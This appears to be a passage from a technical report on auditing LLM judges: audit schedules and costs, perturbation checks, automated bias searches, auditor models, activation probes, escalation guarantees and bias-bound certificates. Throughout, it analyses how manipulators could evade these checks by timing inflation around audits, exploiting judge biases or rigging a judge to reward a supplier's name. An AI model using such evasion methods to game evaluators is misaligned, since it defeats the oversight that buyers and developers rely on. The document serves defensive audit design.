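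For language-model applications in general, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives rough costs of $1,000 or more per thousand human evaluations and $10 to $50 per thousand machine evaluations. The machine range looks high next to the buyer's judge and the proof graders, which cost about $1 and $2 per thousand verdicts. Even at $50 per thousand, a model judge costs at most a twentieth as much as human evaluators.

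Machine verdicts are so much cheaper than human reviews that they are worth buying if they reduce the number of reviews needed. In Kim's example with ρ² at 0.7, 65 human reviews and 2,000 machine verdicts give the same precision as 100 human reviews and 400 machine verdicts. The 35 reviews saved would cost about $3,000 at GDPval's price, while the 1,600 extra machine verdicts would cost between $16 and $80 at Commey's. Buying even more verdicts could save at most five more reviews, because at least 60 are needed for that precision.

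### How many verdicts the judge issues before discovery

Audit delay is the time from the start of a manipulation to its discovery. Suppose the judge issues V verdicts a day and the buyer audits the judge every T days. Each audit detects the manipulation with probability p, and the reviewers report L days after the audit.

If the manipulation starts at a random moment between two audits, the next audit is T/2 days away on average. If the audits succeed or fail independently, the buyer needs 1/p of them on average, including the one that succeeds. It therefore waits through another 1/p − 1 intervals of T days. Adding the reporting time gives an average delay of T/2 + T(1/p − 1) + L days, so the expected number of verdicts before discovery is

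V · (T(1/p − 1/2) + L)

If the judge issues 100,000 verdicts a day, and monthly audits (T = 30) each have an 80% chance of detecting the problem and take five days to report, the average delay is 22.5 + 5 = 27.5 days. The judge issues 2.75 million verdicts in that time. In the running example, 1% of them, or 27,500, are inflated.

The next table shows what the buyer could gain by changing its audit. It is based on the audit that compares reviewers' scores with the judge's. That audit needs 69 reviews per supplier for 80% power and 98 for 95%.

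| Audit | Reviews per 30 days | Verdicts before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days, 80% power, 5 days to report | 6,900 | 2.75 million |
| Every 15 days, 80% power, 5 days to report | 13,800 | 1.63 million |
| Every 30 days, 95% power, 5 days to report | 9,800 | 2.16 million |
| Every 30 days, 80% power, 1 day to report | 6,900 | 2.35 million |

Halving the interval between audits gives the largest reduction in the number of verdicts let through, but it doubles the work. Raising the statistical power of each audit to 95% adds about 42% to the work and gives roughly half that reduction. Raising it further hardly helps, because even a perfect monthly audit would let through 2 million verdicts on average.

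The buyer gains nothing by splitting one large audit into two small ones and judging each separately. If reviewers object to seven in ten altered verdicts, a monthly audit of 33 replies per supplier has an 84% chance of detecting the alterations. With two audits a month of 17 replies each, under the same limit on false alarms, each audit has only a 39% chance, and the average wait for detection rises from 21 days to 31.

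Auditors can realistically report on a simple task in five days, since ten people who each review for six hours a day can finish 6,900 replies in that time. If each reply took 109 minutes to review, the same team would need about 209 days, and the judge would issue some 23 million verdicts before anyone reported the problem. A team of 100 experts would finish in about three weeks, but few buyers could find that many.

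The formula holds only if p is the same in every audit. If the sample covers the whole month and the manipulation began only last week, most of the sampled verdicts predate it, and the first audit is much less likely to detect it. Sampling only the latest verdicts avoids this problem but misses manipulation that has already stopped.

The assumption that audits are independent is more doubtful. An average power of 80% could mean that reviewers always catch four out of five kinds of manipulation and never catch the fifth, perhaps because they share the judge's preferences. More audits by the same people would then not detect the fifth kind, so no average delay can be calculated for it.

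More frequent audits also produce more false alarms. If each audit has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, monthly audits cause up to 0.6 false alarms a year on average. If the buyer responds to an alarm by re-judging a full day's 1,000 verdicts for the suspected supplier, the work takes 40 hours for a simple task or about 1,800 hours for an expert one.

### Damage that a new ranking does not repair

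If the verdicts were used only to produce a ranking, the buyer can re-judge the favoured supplier's replies and publish a corrected table, but it can't reverse last month's orders. The damage is harder to undo if the verdicts were used to select training examples for a model.

*RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a system of this kind behind the recommendations on Taobao, a Chinese shopping app. Its language models infer shoppers' interests, suggest products and write short explanations. They also generate some of their own training examples, which people and model judges filter. The developers collected 21,100 examples this way just for inferring shoppers' interests.

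If someone manipulated such a judge for a month, the developers would have to find the examples it wrongly accepted, return to a copy of the model from before the manipulation and repeat the training. If the affected model had already generated the next round of examples, those would be suspect too, even if a judge that had not been manipulated accepted them. Developers can do this only if they have kept the old model and a record of which verdict admitted each example. The audit delay therefore matters more in training, and it may be worth holding back new examples until an audit has covered them.

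### When to audit

Fixed audit dates make planning easier for everyone, including a manipulator. If the buyer always samples the last week of the month, someone can inflate scores for the first 23 days, stop for a week and never be detected. Sampling the whole month prevents this, because the inflated verdicts remain in the records. But a manipulator who starts just after the cut-off date still gains time, because the next audit is T days away instead of T/2. The expected number of verdicts becomes V · (T/p + L), rising from 2.75 million to 4.25 million.

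If audit dates are random, a manipulator can't know when to stop before an audit. The simplest method is to audit each day with a probability of one in 30. The next audit is then 30 days away on average whenever the manipulation starts, so the expected number is again 4.25 million. Random dates are therefore no faster, but the manipulator can no longer gain from timing. They also make the reviewers' workload uneven, and there is a 13% chance that two months pass without an audit.

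A compromise is to pick one random day in each month. This gives about 2.95 million verdicts if the manipulation starts at a random time. Anyone who notices that this month's audit is over knows there won't be another until next month, so the buyer should keep the dates confidential or occasionally add a second audit.

Taobao's developers check their automated judge at each major update, a practice they call milestone-based human supervision. Experts label recent outputs, and the developers compare these labels with the judge's verdicts. If the judge has become substantially worse, they train it further on the new labels. *RecGPT Technical Report* explains that large-scale manual evaluation would be too expensive and would slow development too much.

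This puts the experts' time where a change is most likely to have affected quality. The developers designed it for a judge that gradually falls behind as products and customers change, and it suits that case. It is weaker against manipulation, because a supplier can change its writing, or an employee can change stored scores, without waiting for a new version. If major versions came every 90 days, the formula would give 7.25 million verdicts, and a manipulator could exceed that by starting right after a release. Retraining may also remove the evidence, so a buyer that finds its judge has become worse should save a copy and look for the cause before repairing it.

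The last option is to spread the 6,900 monthly reviews evenly, with a random sample of 230 a day, or a little over two per supplier. This detects a one-point inflation no faster than a monthly audit, because it takes 30 days to collect 69 reviews of the favoured supplier's replies. The buyer would need somewhat more reviews than that to allow for checking the results every day. But a three-point inflation needs only about eight reviews, which take less than four days to collect. Reviewers can also report each day's results immediately, and a manipulator has no period free of review.

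For a simple task, daily samples with extra reviews after each new version seem best. For expert tasks, small daily samples may be impractical if the buyer has to hire specialists for a few days at a time. These comparisons come from calculations, not trials, and a real manipulator may behave differently.

### Running costs of access controls

The costs of access controls are harder to express in one formula because they are spread in small amounts across many people. The staff times below are assumptions.

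Suppose the buyer's employees propose 20 rubric changes a month. For each one, somebody spends half an hour writing the request, two approvers spend half an hour each, and a reviewer spends two hours reading 50 affected replies. The total is 70 hours a month, about a quarter of the time that 6,900 simple reviews take. Engineers also have to maintain the release software, the logs and the access rights. That work probably takes about the same time regardless of the number of verdicts, so it is a heavier burden for a small company.

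The computing cost of testing the changes is low. Running the judge on 2,000 stored replies for each of the 20 changes produces 40,000 verdicts, which cost $400 to $2,000 at Commey's rates, or about $40 at the token price Hisada and colleagues paid.

Commey recommends testing every change on a smaller set of 50 to 200 cases, which is enough to catch large unintended effects. In one of his experiments, adding general rules to a prompt reduced the number of answers that met the requirements on sources from 26 of 30 to 9. But 200 cases would give the buyer only two per supplier. Its chance of noticing a change that favours one supplier by a point would fall from 88% to about 3%, so the larger set is worth the extra few dollars.

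Separate test environments need not double the hardware. A graphics processor that produces 7,300 verdicts an hour can process the 2,000 replies in about 16 minutes, leaving enough time for the day's live verdicts. But the live judge and the test copy would then share a machine, so an engineer with access to one may be able to reach the other.

Grading an agent's work on a clean machine can also add fairly little time. Starace and colleagues copied each agent's code to a fresh virtual machine and ran it again there before grading. The agents had worked for up to 12 hours, but their code ran for an average of 5.5 minutes. The researchers also allowed up to 12 hours for the second run, so this step could take much longer if agents write more ambitious programs.

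Slower corrections may be the largest drawback. Suppose the shop shortens its deadline for returns and the rubric still rewards replies that state the old one. If this affects 5% of replies and approving the correction takes three days, the judge issues 15,000 wrong verdicts before the rubric is corrected. Two such cases a month would produce 30,000, more than the 27,500 that the favoured supplier gains before a monthly audit finds the manipulation.

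The buyer can reduce the harm from delay with an emergency procedure. One approver could release an urgent correction within half a day, and a second could check it the next day. The delay to each correction would then cause 2,500 wrong verdicts instead of 15,000. A manipulator might call an ordinary change urgent, so the buyer should let emergency changes expire after a few days unless the second approver confirms them.

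Secrecy has a price too, since hidden questions and rubrics keep out independent critics, but it is hard to express in hours or dollars.

### Whether audits are slow and lack rigour at scale

Critics often call human audits slow and lacking in rigour at scale, and they are partly right about the slowness. People can review 6,900 simple replies in a week, and most of the 27.5-day delay comes from waiting for the next audit. Buyers can shorten that wait by paying for more frequent audits. For expert tasks, the reading itself may take months, which a different schedule would not shorten.

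Lack of rigour is a fair criticism of spot checks. With a planned audit, a buyer can calculate beforehand that it has, for example, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point inflation for a single supplier, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. It is hard to see how anyone could calculate a similar figure for an approval rule. But the 80% depends on the buyer's estimates of how often reviewers disagree with an honest judge and how well they recognise an altered verdict, and these are guesses if the buyer has never measured them.

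A higher volume of verdicts doesn't make a manipulation harder to detect, but it increases the damage done in the same number of days. If the same 100 suppliers sent ten times as many replies, the buyer would still need 6,900 reviews per audit, and the audit would still cost $5,520. The judge's monthly bill would rise from about $3,000 to $30,000, and the number of verdicts issued before discovery would also grow tenfold, to 27.5 million.

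The number of suppliers affects the cost of an audit much more. With 1,000 suppliers, the buyer needs 90 reviews of each instead of 69, because more tests mean more false alarms to guard against. An audit then takes 90,000 reviews and costs $72,000 if each review is as quick as a simple task. Detecting small effects is also expensive.

Auditing expert work from 1,000 suppliers at GDPval's price would cost about $7.7 million each time. A buyer with that many suppliers would have to audit only those at the top of the ranking, or accept that it can detect only heavily inflated scores.

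## Automated checks and formal guarantees that reduce the human work

Researchers have developed several automatic methods that could replace some of the 6,900 human reviews in an audit for one-point inflation. All of them still require human work, such as supplying correct answers or deciding what to test for.

### Changes that should not affect a verdict

In a perturbation check, the buyer changes inputs in ways that should not affect the verdict, runs the judge again and counts how many verdicts change. If the judge compares two replies, the simplest change is to swap their order. Nobody has to read the replies, because if the judge picks whichever one comes first, its two verdicts conflict no matter which reply is better.

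Yang and colleagues tried this on LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to be difficult for judges. When they swapped the order of the two replies, MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, and the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32.0%. If one reply in each pair is better, one of two contradictory verdicts must be wrong, so at least 7.35% of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts over both orders were wrong. This calculation needs no human labels. The check doesn't show which verdict is wrong, but the buyer can run every comparison in both orders and count contradictions as ties.

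Some models also give different answers to the same input. Feuer and colleagues ran each judgement five times to measure this variation. The buyer needs a similar baseline before attributing a changed judgement to the order.

A judge can pass the order-swap check and still be badly biased. A judge that always picks the longer reply, or that someone has rigged to pick the favoured supplier, gives the same verdict in either order. The buyer needs a separate perturbation for each suspected bias. To test for length bias, it could remove the friendly sentences from the coat reply and see whether the score falls from 7 to 6. But if friendliness counts in the rubric, a lower score may be correct, and a person has to decide whether it is. People also have to check that rewriting hasn't changed the content, which is why Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, had people rate the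 quality of answers before and after two kinds of rewriting.

A judge that gives every reply a 7 would pass all of these checks, so the buyer also needs to test changes that should lower the score. Software can delete the return deadline from a few hundred good replies, and nobody has to re-judge them to know they are worse. Feuer and colleagues cite research in which model judges rejected fewer than a quarter of faulty outputs.

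Wahi uses test cases that no system can pass without cheating, so a perfect score is evidence of cheating. A reply that repeats a mistake from a fake answer key is similar evidence. In one of his evaluations, agents passed every case by reading stored answers, but they could solve only 68% without them.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Perturbation checks find only the biases that somebody thought to test. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for others. It starts with a list of seven familiar biases and pairs of answers in which the better one is known. A larger model, called the teacher, rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of these biases. The judge then chooses between the answers and explains its choice.

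When the judge chooses wrongly, the system prompts it to explain its mistaken reasoning further. The teacher identifies any bias the explanation seems to reveal and merges duplicates. Since a judge's explanation may not give the real reason for its choice, the system then tests each new bias on separate pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. The teacher rewrites the worse answers to exploit the new bias. If the judge then makes more mistakes, the system adds that bias to the list and repeats the search, up to four times.

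The researchers found between 14 and 48 such biases in each of seven small judges. These included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. Exploiting the biases raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

Some of these biases may be noise. One extra mistake among about 600 pairs is enough to put a bias on the list, and a rewrite with no systematic effect would add at least one nearly half the time. The average rise in the error rate is also somewhat inflated, because the system discards biases that don't raise it.

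Length may explain more of the effect than Lai and colleagues suggest. In a separate test, rewriting raised Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4% and made the answers about a third longer. When the researchers cut the rewritten answers to roughly their original length, the error rate fell to 27.9%. They reasonably take the remaining three points as evidence that length isn't the whole explanation, but most of the rise had disappeared. The result is difficult to interpret, though, because cutting an answer short can also make it worse, and so easier to reject.

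The search finds biases so people don't have to think them up, but it still needs pairs with known right answers. The researchers also used four human annotators to help turn ten of the biases into a harder benchmark, JudgeBench-Pro. Of the 1,341 rewritten pairs that had fooled another model, the annotators removed 163 in which the two answers were equivalent.

A search that stops finding biases may have run out of examples. A single round found 12 biases in a Mistral judge when it used a quarter of one large dataset, and 27 when it used all of it. The teacher is also unlikely to propose a secret phrase that somebody has trained the judge to reward.

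A supplier can run the same search. The ten biases in JudgeBench-Pro came from a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but GPT-4o got 74.7% of the benchmark's pairs wrong. GPT-4o would err less often on ordinary pairs, because the benchmark includes only pairs that another judge had misjudged. Still, the result suggests that a supplier could find useful weaknesses on its own computer without access to the buyer's judge.

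### A second model as auditor

*Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one model can correct another's biased judgements. The first model, Qwen2.5-72B, answered a question and wrote out its reasoning. An auditor model from a different developer then read the question, reasoning and answer, and gave the final answer. The auditor was not told that the first model might be biased.

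Most of the questions came from multiple-choice exams, with a misleading cue added. The cue was a claim that most people or leading experts chose a particular answer, an irrelevant remark about that answer, or the user's own opinion. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were correct, with 200 questions for each cue.

| Auditor | Majority | Experts | Irrelevant remark | User's opinion | Average |
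|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0 | 66.5 | 95.5 | 65.5 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 88.7 | 82.8 | 94.0 | 64.0 | 82.4 |
| GLM-5 | 57.5 | 71.5 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 77.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 90.5 | 82.5 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.5 | 58.5 | 79.0 | 69.0 | 62.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 60.5 |

No auditor was best for every cue, and only GPT-4o clearly improved the average. Kimi-K2.5 lowered it the most, although it was right 88.6% of the time when it answered the same questions alone. With the majority cue, the two models scored 83.0% and 87.5% separately but only 40.0% together. This drop is hard to explain, since the reasoning provided was mostly correct, but the prompt or the way the software parsed the answers may have caused part of it.

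The researchers then chose an auditor for each cue by comparing the candidates on 400 questions with known answers. On another 400 questions, accuracy was 88.4% with the chosen auditors, 82.4% when GPT-4o audited everything and 80.5% without an auditor. Almost all the advantage over GPT-4o came from using GLM-5 when the user gave an opinion. The method assumes the buyer already knows which bias is present. If the buyer wrongly suspects flattery and sends a majority claim to GLM-5, accuracy falls to 57.5%.

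Replacing the judge might work as well as auditing it. Kimi-K2.5 reached 88.6% without any auditor, about the same as the best result from choosing auditors. In a smaller test with pairs of texts that people had compared, Qwen's accuracy rose from 25.5% to 53.0% with GPT-4o as its auditor, but GPT-4o reached 58.5% by itself. Wang and colleagues consider a company that can't replace its judge, for instance because of a contract.

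An auditor also cannot correct errors that it shares with the judge. When Yang and colleagues ran the same judge several times and took a majority vote, the correlation between the runs' errors on LLMBar was about 0.7 for MiniMax models and about 0.95 for Qwen3 models. With a correlation of ρ, n votes carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, so five MiniMax votes carry about as much as 1.3 independent ones. Different models share errors too, as the panel of 32 judges showed. If a buyer has people review only the verdicts on which two models disagree, the review will miss the errors that both models make.

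A second judge could save a lot of human work in detecting other kinds of manipulation. The buyer could have a different model score all 100,000 daily replies with the approved rubric, without seeing the first judge's scores. At the token price from the Japanese medical study, this would cost about $100 a day. If the difference between the two judges' scores for a reply has a standard deviation of two points, the average difference for one supplier's 1,000 replies has a standard error of only 0.06 points. A one-point inflation caused by an altered rubric, a rigged judge or edited scores would therefore stand out on the first day. People could then review 69 replies from the suspected supplier instead of 6,900 from all suppliers.

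People would still have to review differences between the two judges' scores, because honest judges may also differ on one supplier's style. If a supplier has written its replies to please language models in general, both judges may inflate its scores, and comparing them will not reveal the inflation.

### Looking inside the judge

Xu and colleagues tried to predict unfair scores from the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. They took answers to 4,500 questions and added irrelevant cues of seven types, such as a claim that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. For each type, they compared the activations with and without the cue and found a characteristic direction in which the activations shifted.

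When the researchers added a shift along these directions to a clean answer's activations, the judge scored the answer as if the cue were there. Subtracting the shift from a biased case largely restored the original score. Random shifts of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

A simple statistical model then used these directions to predict whether a cue would lower the score by at least one point. On three benchmarks not used in training, it reached an AUC of 0.82, meaning that a randomly chosen lowered score would get a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen unaffected one 82% of the time. A language model given only the text reached 0.63. A more complex predictor did better than the simple model on the benchmarks used in training but fell to 0.75 on the new ones.

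An AUC of 0.82 is high enough to help reviewers choose which verdicts to read, but not high enough to replace the reviewers. Suppose 1% of verdicts are affected and the risk estimates follow a bell curve among both affected and unaffected verdicts. The 5% of verdicts with the highest estimates would then contain about 35% of the affected ones. Reviewers who read only those would find a problem in 7% of them, compared with 1% in a random sample, but would miss about two-thirds of the affected verdicts.

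This predictor detects scores that are too low, while a favoured supplier's scores are too high. Most of the favourable cues in the study had little effect, and claiming that reviewers liked an answer lowered its score. The exception was a sentence stating that the response had been carefully revised, which raised scores from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, by about 0.8 points on average. A supplier could easily add such a sentence to every reply. To catch it, the buyer would have to know the cue or a similar one beforehand and train a predictor on inflated scores.

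The method also requires access to the judge's activations, which companies that host models normally don't provide. Xu and colleagues did this part of the study on three models that anyone can download.

### Sending uncertain verdicts to a stronger judge

Another way to save human work is to accept the verdicts a judge model gives with high confidence and escalate the rest. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts with a cheap judge that compares two texts and outputs a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold λ, a stronger model takes over. If the strongest model's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict.

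To set the threshold, people first label 500 comparisons. The system begins with a very strict threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people and calculates an upper limit for the true rate. It stops before this limit exceeds the buyer's tolerance α. The result is the guarantee

P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

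which holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of labelled comparisons. The researchers set δ to 0.1.

A model's reported confidence of 90% doesn't necessarily mean that human annotators will agree with it 90% of the time. GPT-4-turbo's confidence was off by about 22 percentage points on average in one dataset. Jung and colleagues reduced the average error to under ten points by showing the model a few choices made by one human annotator and asking it to judge as that person would. They did this for five annotators and averaged the results.

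The researchers tested the system on a set of text summaries with a target of 90% agreement, repeating the experiment with 1,000 random divisions of the data. The system met the target in 90.8% of the divisions but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the comparisons. With a 90% threshold on GPT-4-turbo's own confidence instead, the system gave a verdict on 89.6% of the comparisons but met the target in only 42.0% of the divisions. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) presents a better way to estimate confidence, but it still uses 500 labelled comparisons.

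If the buyer got the same coverage, the system would leave 44,300 replies a day without a verdict. People would need almost 1,800 hours to review them at 2.4 minutes each. Leaving them out would avoid this work, but the ranking would then depend only on the replies that are easy to judge. Accepting less agreement increases coverage. With a target of 80% agreement on chatbot conversations, the system gave a verdict on 79.1% of them.

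Only low confidence triggers escalation, so a confidently wrong verdict never reaches the stronger judge. If someone has rigged the judge to prefer one supplier with 99% confidence, the system accepts all those verdicts. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that judges can also be confidently wrong without tampering. When they assessed prose without a reference text, all the language models tested were hardly better than chance but still confident.

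The guarantee can hold while this happens, because it covers the average of all accepted verdicts. Suppose people agree with 92% of the accepted verdicts on other suppliers and with none of those on the favoured supplier, which make up 1% of the total. Overall agreement is still 91%, above the target. Only about five of the 500 labelled comparisons would involve the favoured supplier, so they would hardly affect the threshold. If the manipulation began after people had labelled the 500 comparisons, the labelled data would not reflect it at all.

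### A mathematical limit on the effect of bias

Feuer and colleagues want a guarantee that covers every verdict and needs no human labels. They call their method average bias-boundedness. It starts with a fixed batch of items D, for which the judge produces a list of scores f(D). A program makes a random change to one item that shouldn't affect its score, such as a change of formatting. The altered batch is D′. The root-mean-square sensitivity measures how much the scores typically move:

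Δ = √(average of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖²)

Here ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared score differences. If the judge scores every item separately, this distance is the change in one score.

The method then adds random noise to the scores. If M(D) is the list of noisy scores, the guarantee is

P(‖M(D) − M(D′)‖ > τ) ≤ δ

For example, if τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, a random change of this kind has at most a 1% chance of moving the scores by more than half a point.

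The algorithm first scores the original batch. It then makes a number of random changes, scores each altered batch and estimates Δ. If τ is greater than Δ√(2/δ), it draws noise for each score from a bell curve with standard deviation σ and adds it. The noise must satisfy

σ ≤ (τ − Δ√(2/δ)) / √(2(d + 2√(d ln(2/δ)) + 2 ln(2/δ)))

where d is the number of scores and ln is the natural logarithm.

The proof divides the 1% risk, δ, equally between the bias and the noise. By Markov's inequality, the bias moves the scores by more than Δ√(2/δ) with probability at most δ/2. The limit on σ ensures that the noise exceeds the rest of τ with probability at most δ/2. The total risk is therefore at most δ.

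The condition on Δ is very strict. With τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, √(2/δ) is about 14.1, so Δ must be below about 0.035. If a judge gives whole-number scores and a change of formatting sometimes moves a score by one point, it must do so in no more than about one case in 800 to meet the condition. The paper gives τ as 0.5 in its abstract and figures but as 0.05 in its list of settings, which would require Δ to be below 0.0035.

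### What the noise and the shrinking do

The theorem sets only an upper limit on the noise, and its proof also works with none. Without noise, Markov's inequality alone gives a risk of at most Δ²/τ², which is less than δ/2 whenever the algorithm's condition holds. The noise therefore adds nothing to the guarantee, and it lowers the largest allowed Δ from 0.05 to 0.035.

The formula for σ also allows less noise for more biased judges. With 500 scores, τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the allowed standard deviation is 0.014 points if Δ is zero and 0.006 if Δ is 0.02. By contrast, in differential privacy, which inspired the method, more sensitive data require more noise.

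Most judges would not meet the condition as they are, so Feuer and colleagues first shrink the scores towards a central value μ. A score x becomes αx + (1 − α)μ, with α between 0 and 1. This reduces the sensitivity from Δ to αΔ, so any judge can meet the condition if α is small enough. With Δ = 0.5, α has to be about 0.07.

Shrinking scores towards a central value reduces real differences by the same factor as bias. Suppose the central value is 7 and two suppliers average 7.8 and 6.8. After shrinking, they average 7.06 and 6.99. The buyer sees a gap of 0.07 points instead of one point, whether the gap came from better replies or from manipulation. If it came from manipulation, the favoured supplier is still ahead.

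The tolerance of half a point does not shrink with the scores. Half a point on the new scale equals about seven points on the original ten-point scale. The certificate may look the same for a stable judge and an erratic one, but for the erratic one it guarantees almost nothing about the original scores. Shrinking the scores can also change decisions that use a fixed cutoff. If the buyer sends customers every reply that scores at least 6, a reply that originally scored 2 now scores 6.65 and is sent.

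Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions. They report that the new scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings, and above 80% for most combinations of judge and bias. For one judge, QwQ-32B, they give the correlation after correcting for formatting as 88% in one place and 81% in another.

A high correlation shows that the method preserved the original scores, including any bias in them. Shrinking every score towards the same value leaves the correlation at 100%, so any drop presumably comes from the noise, which the guarantee doesn't depend on.

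One of the two biases in the experiments, how far a judge's overall score departs from its scores on the individual criteria, also fits the theorem poorly. The theorem requires sensitivity to be measured by changing an item and scoring it again. The researchers instead predict the overall score from the criterion scores with a regression and use √(1 − R²) as the sensitivity, where R² is the share of the variation that the regression explains. R² ranged from 0.10 to 0.74 across judges, which gives sensitivities between 0.51 and 0.95. If the algorithm used these values directly, α would have to be between about 0.04 and 0.07.

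A buyer that only wants to know how often formatting moves a score by more than half a point can try random formatting changes and count how many do. If none of 299 changes moves a score that far, the buyer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. This method requires no noise, shrinking or human labels, and it covers the same kinds of change as the theorem.

### Whether a manipulator stays within the limit

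Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only to one batch of items and to the kinds of change that the program makes, and that it does not cover accuracy or any unknown bias larger than those measured.

The measured sensitivity may also be too low. Suppose one formatting change in a hundred moves a score by three points and the others have no effect. The true Δ is 0.3, but an algorithm that tries 50 changes has a 61% chance of missing the one that matters and estimating Δ as zero. The researchers recommend trying many changes or adding a safety margin.

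The guarantee covers an average over random changes because a guarantee against the worst possible change would be too strict to use. This is justified by the assumption that whoever runs the evaluation also controls the judge and its setting, so nobody chooses items to cause trouble. The buyer can't assume that, because suppliers write the replies. If a supplier finds a phrase that adds a full point to its score, it will use that phrase every time, which gives this change a sensitivity of 1, far above 0.035.

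The experiments make this problem worse by taking the root mean square of the sensitivities to different biases. The guarantee then holds if one of the biases occurs at random, but a manipulator would pick the most effective one. The buyer should prefer the more cautious version that the paper also describes, which uses the largest sensitivity.

The guarantee also covers only batches that differ in a single item, but the favoured supplier can alter all 1,000 of its daily replies. Even if each change stays within the half-point tolerance, the supplier's average score can rise by half a point, which may be enough to rank it first.

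Someone who rigs the judge before the test doesn't need to stay within any limit. If the judge adds a point whenever it sees the favoured supplier's name, the original batch and the altered one both get the extra point, and the difference between them is zero. The judge could pass with the best possible sensitivity. The program would reveal the problem only if someone had thought to include changes of supplier name.
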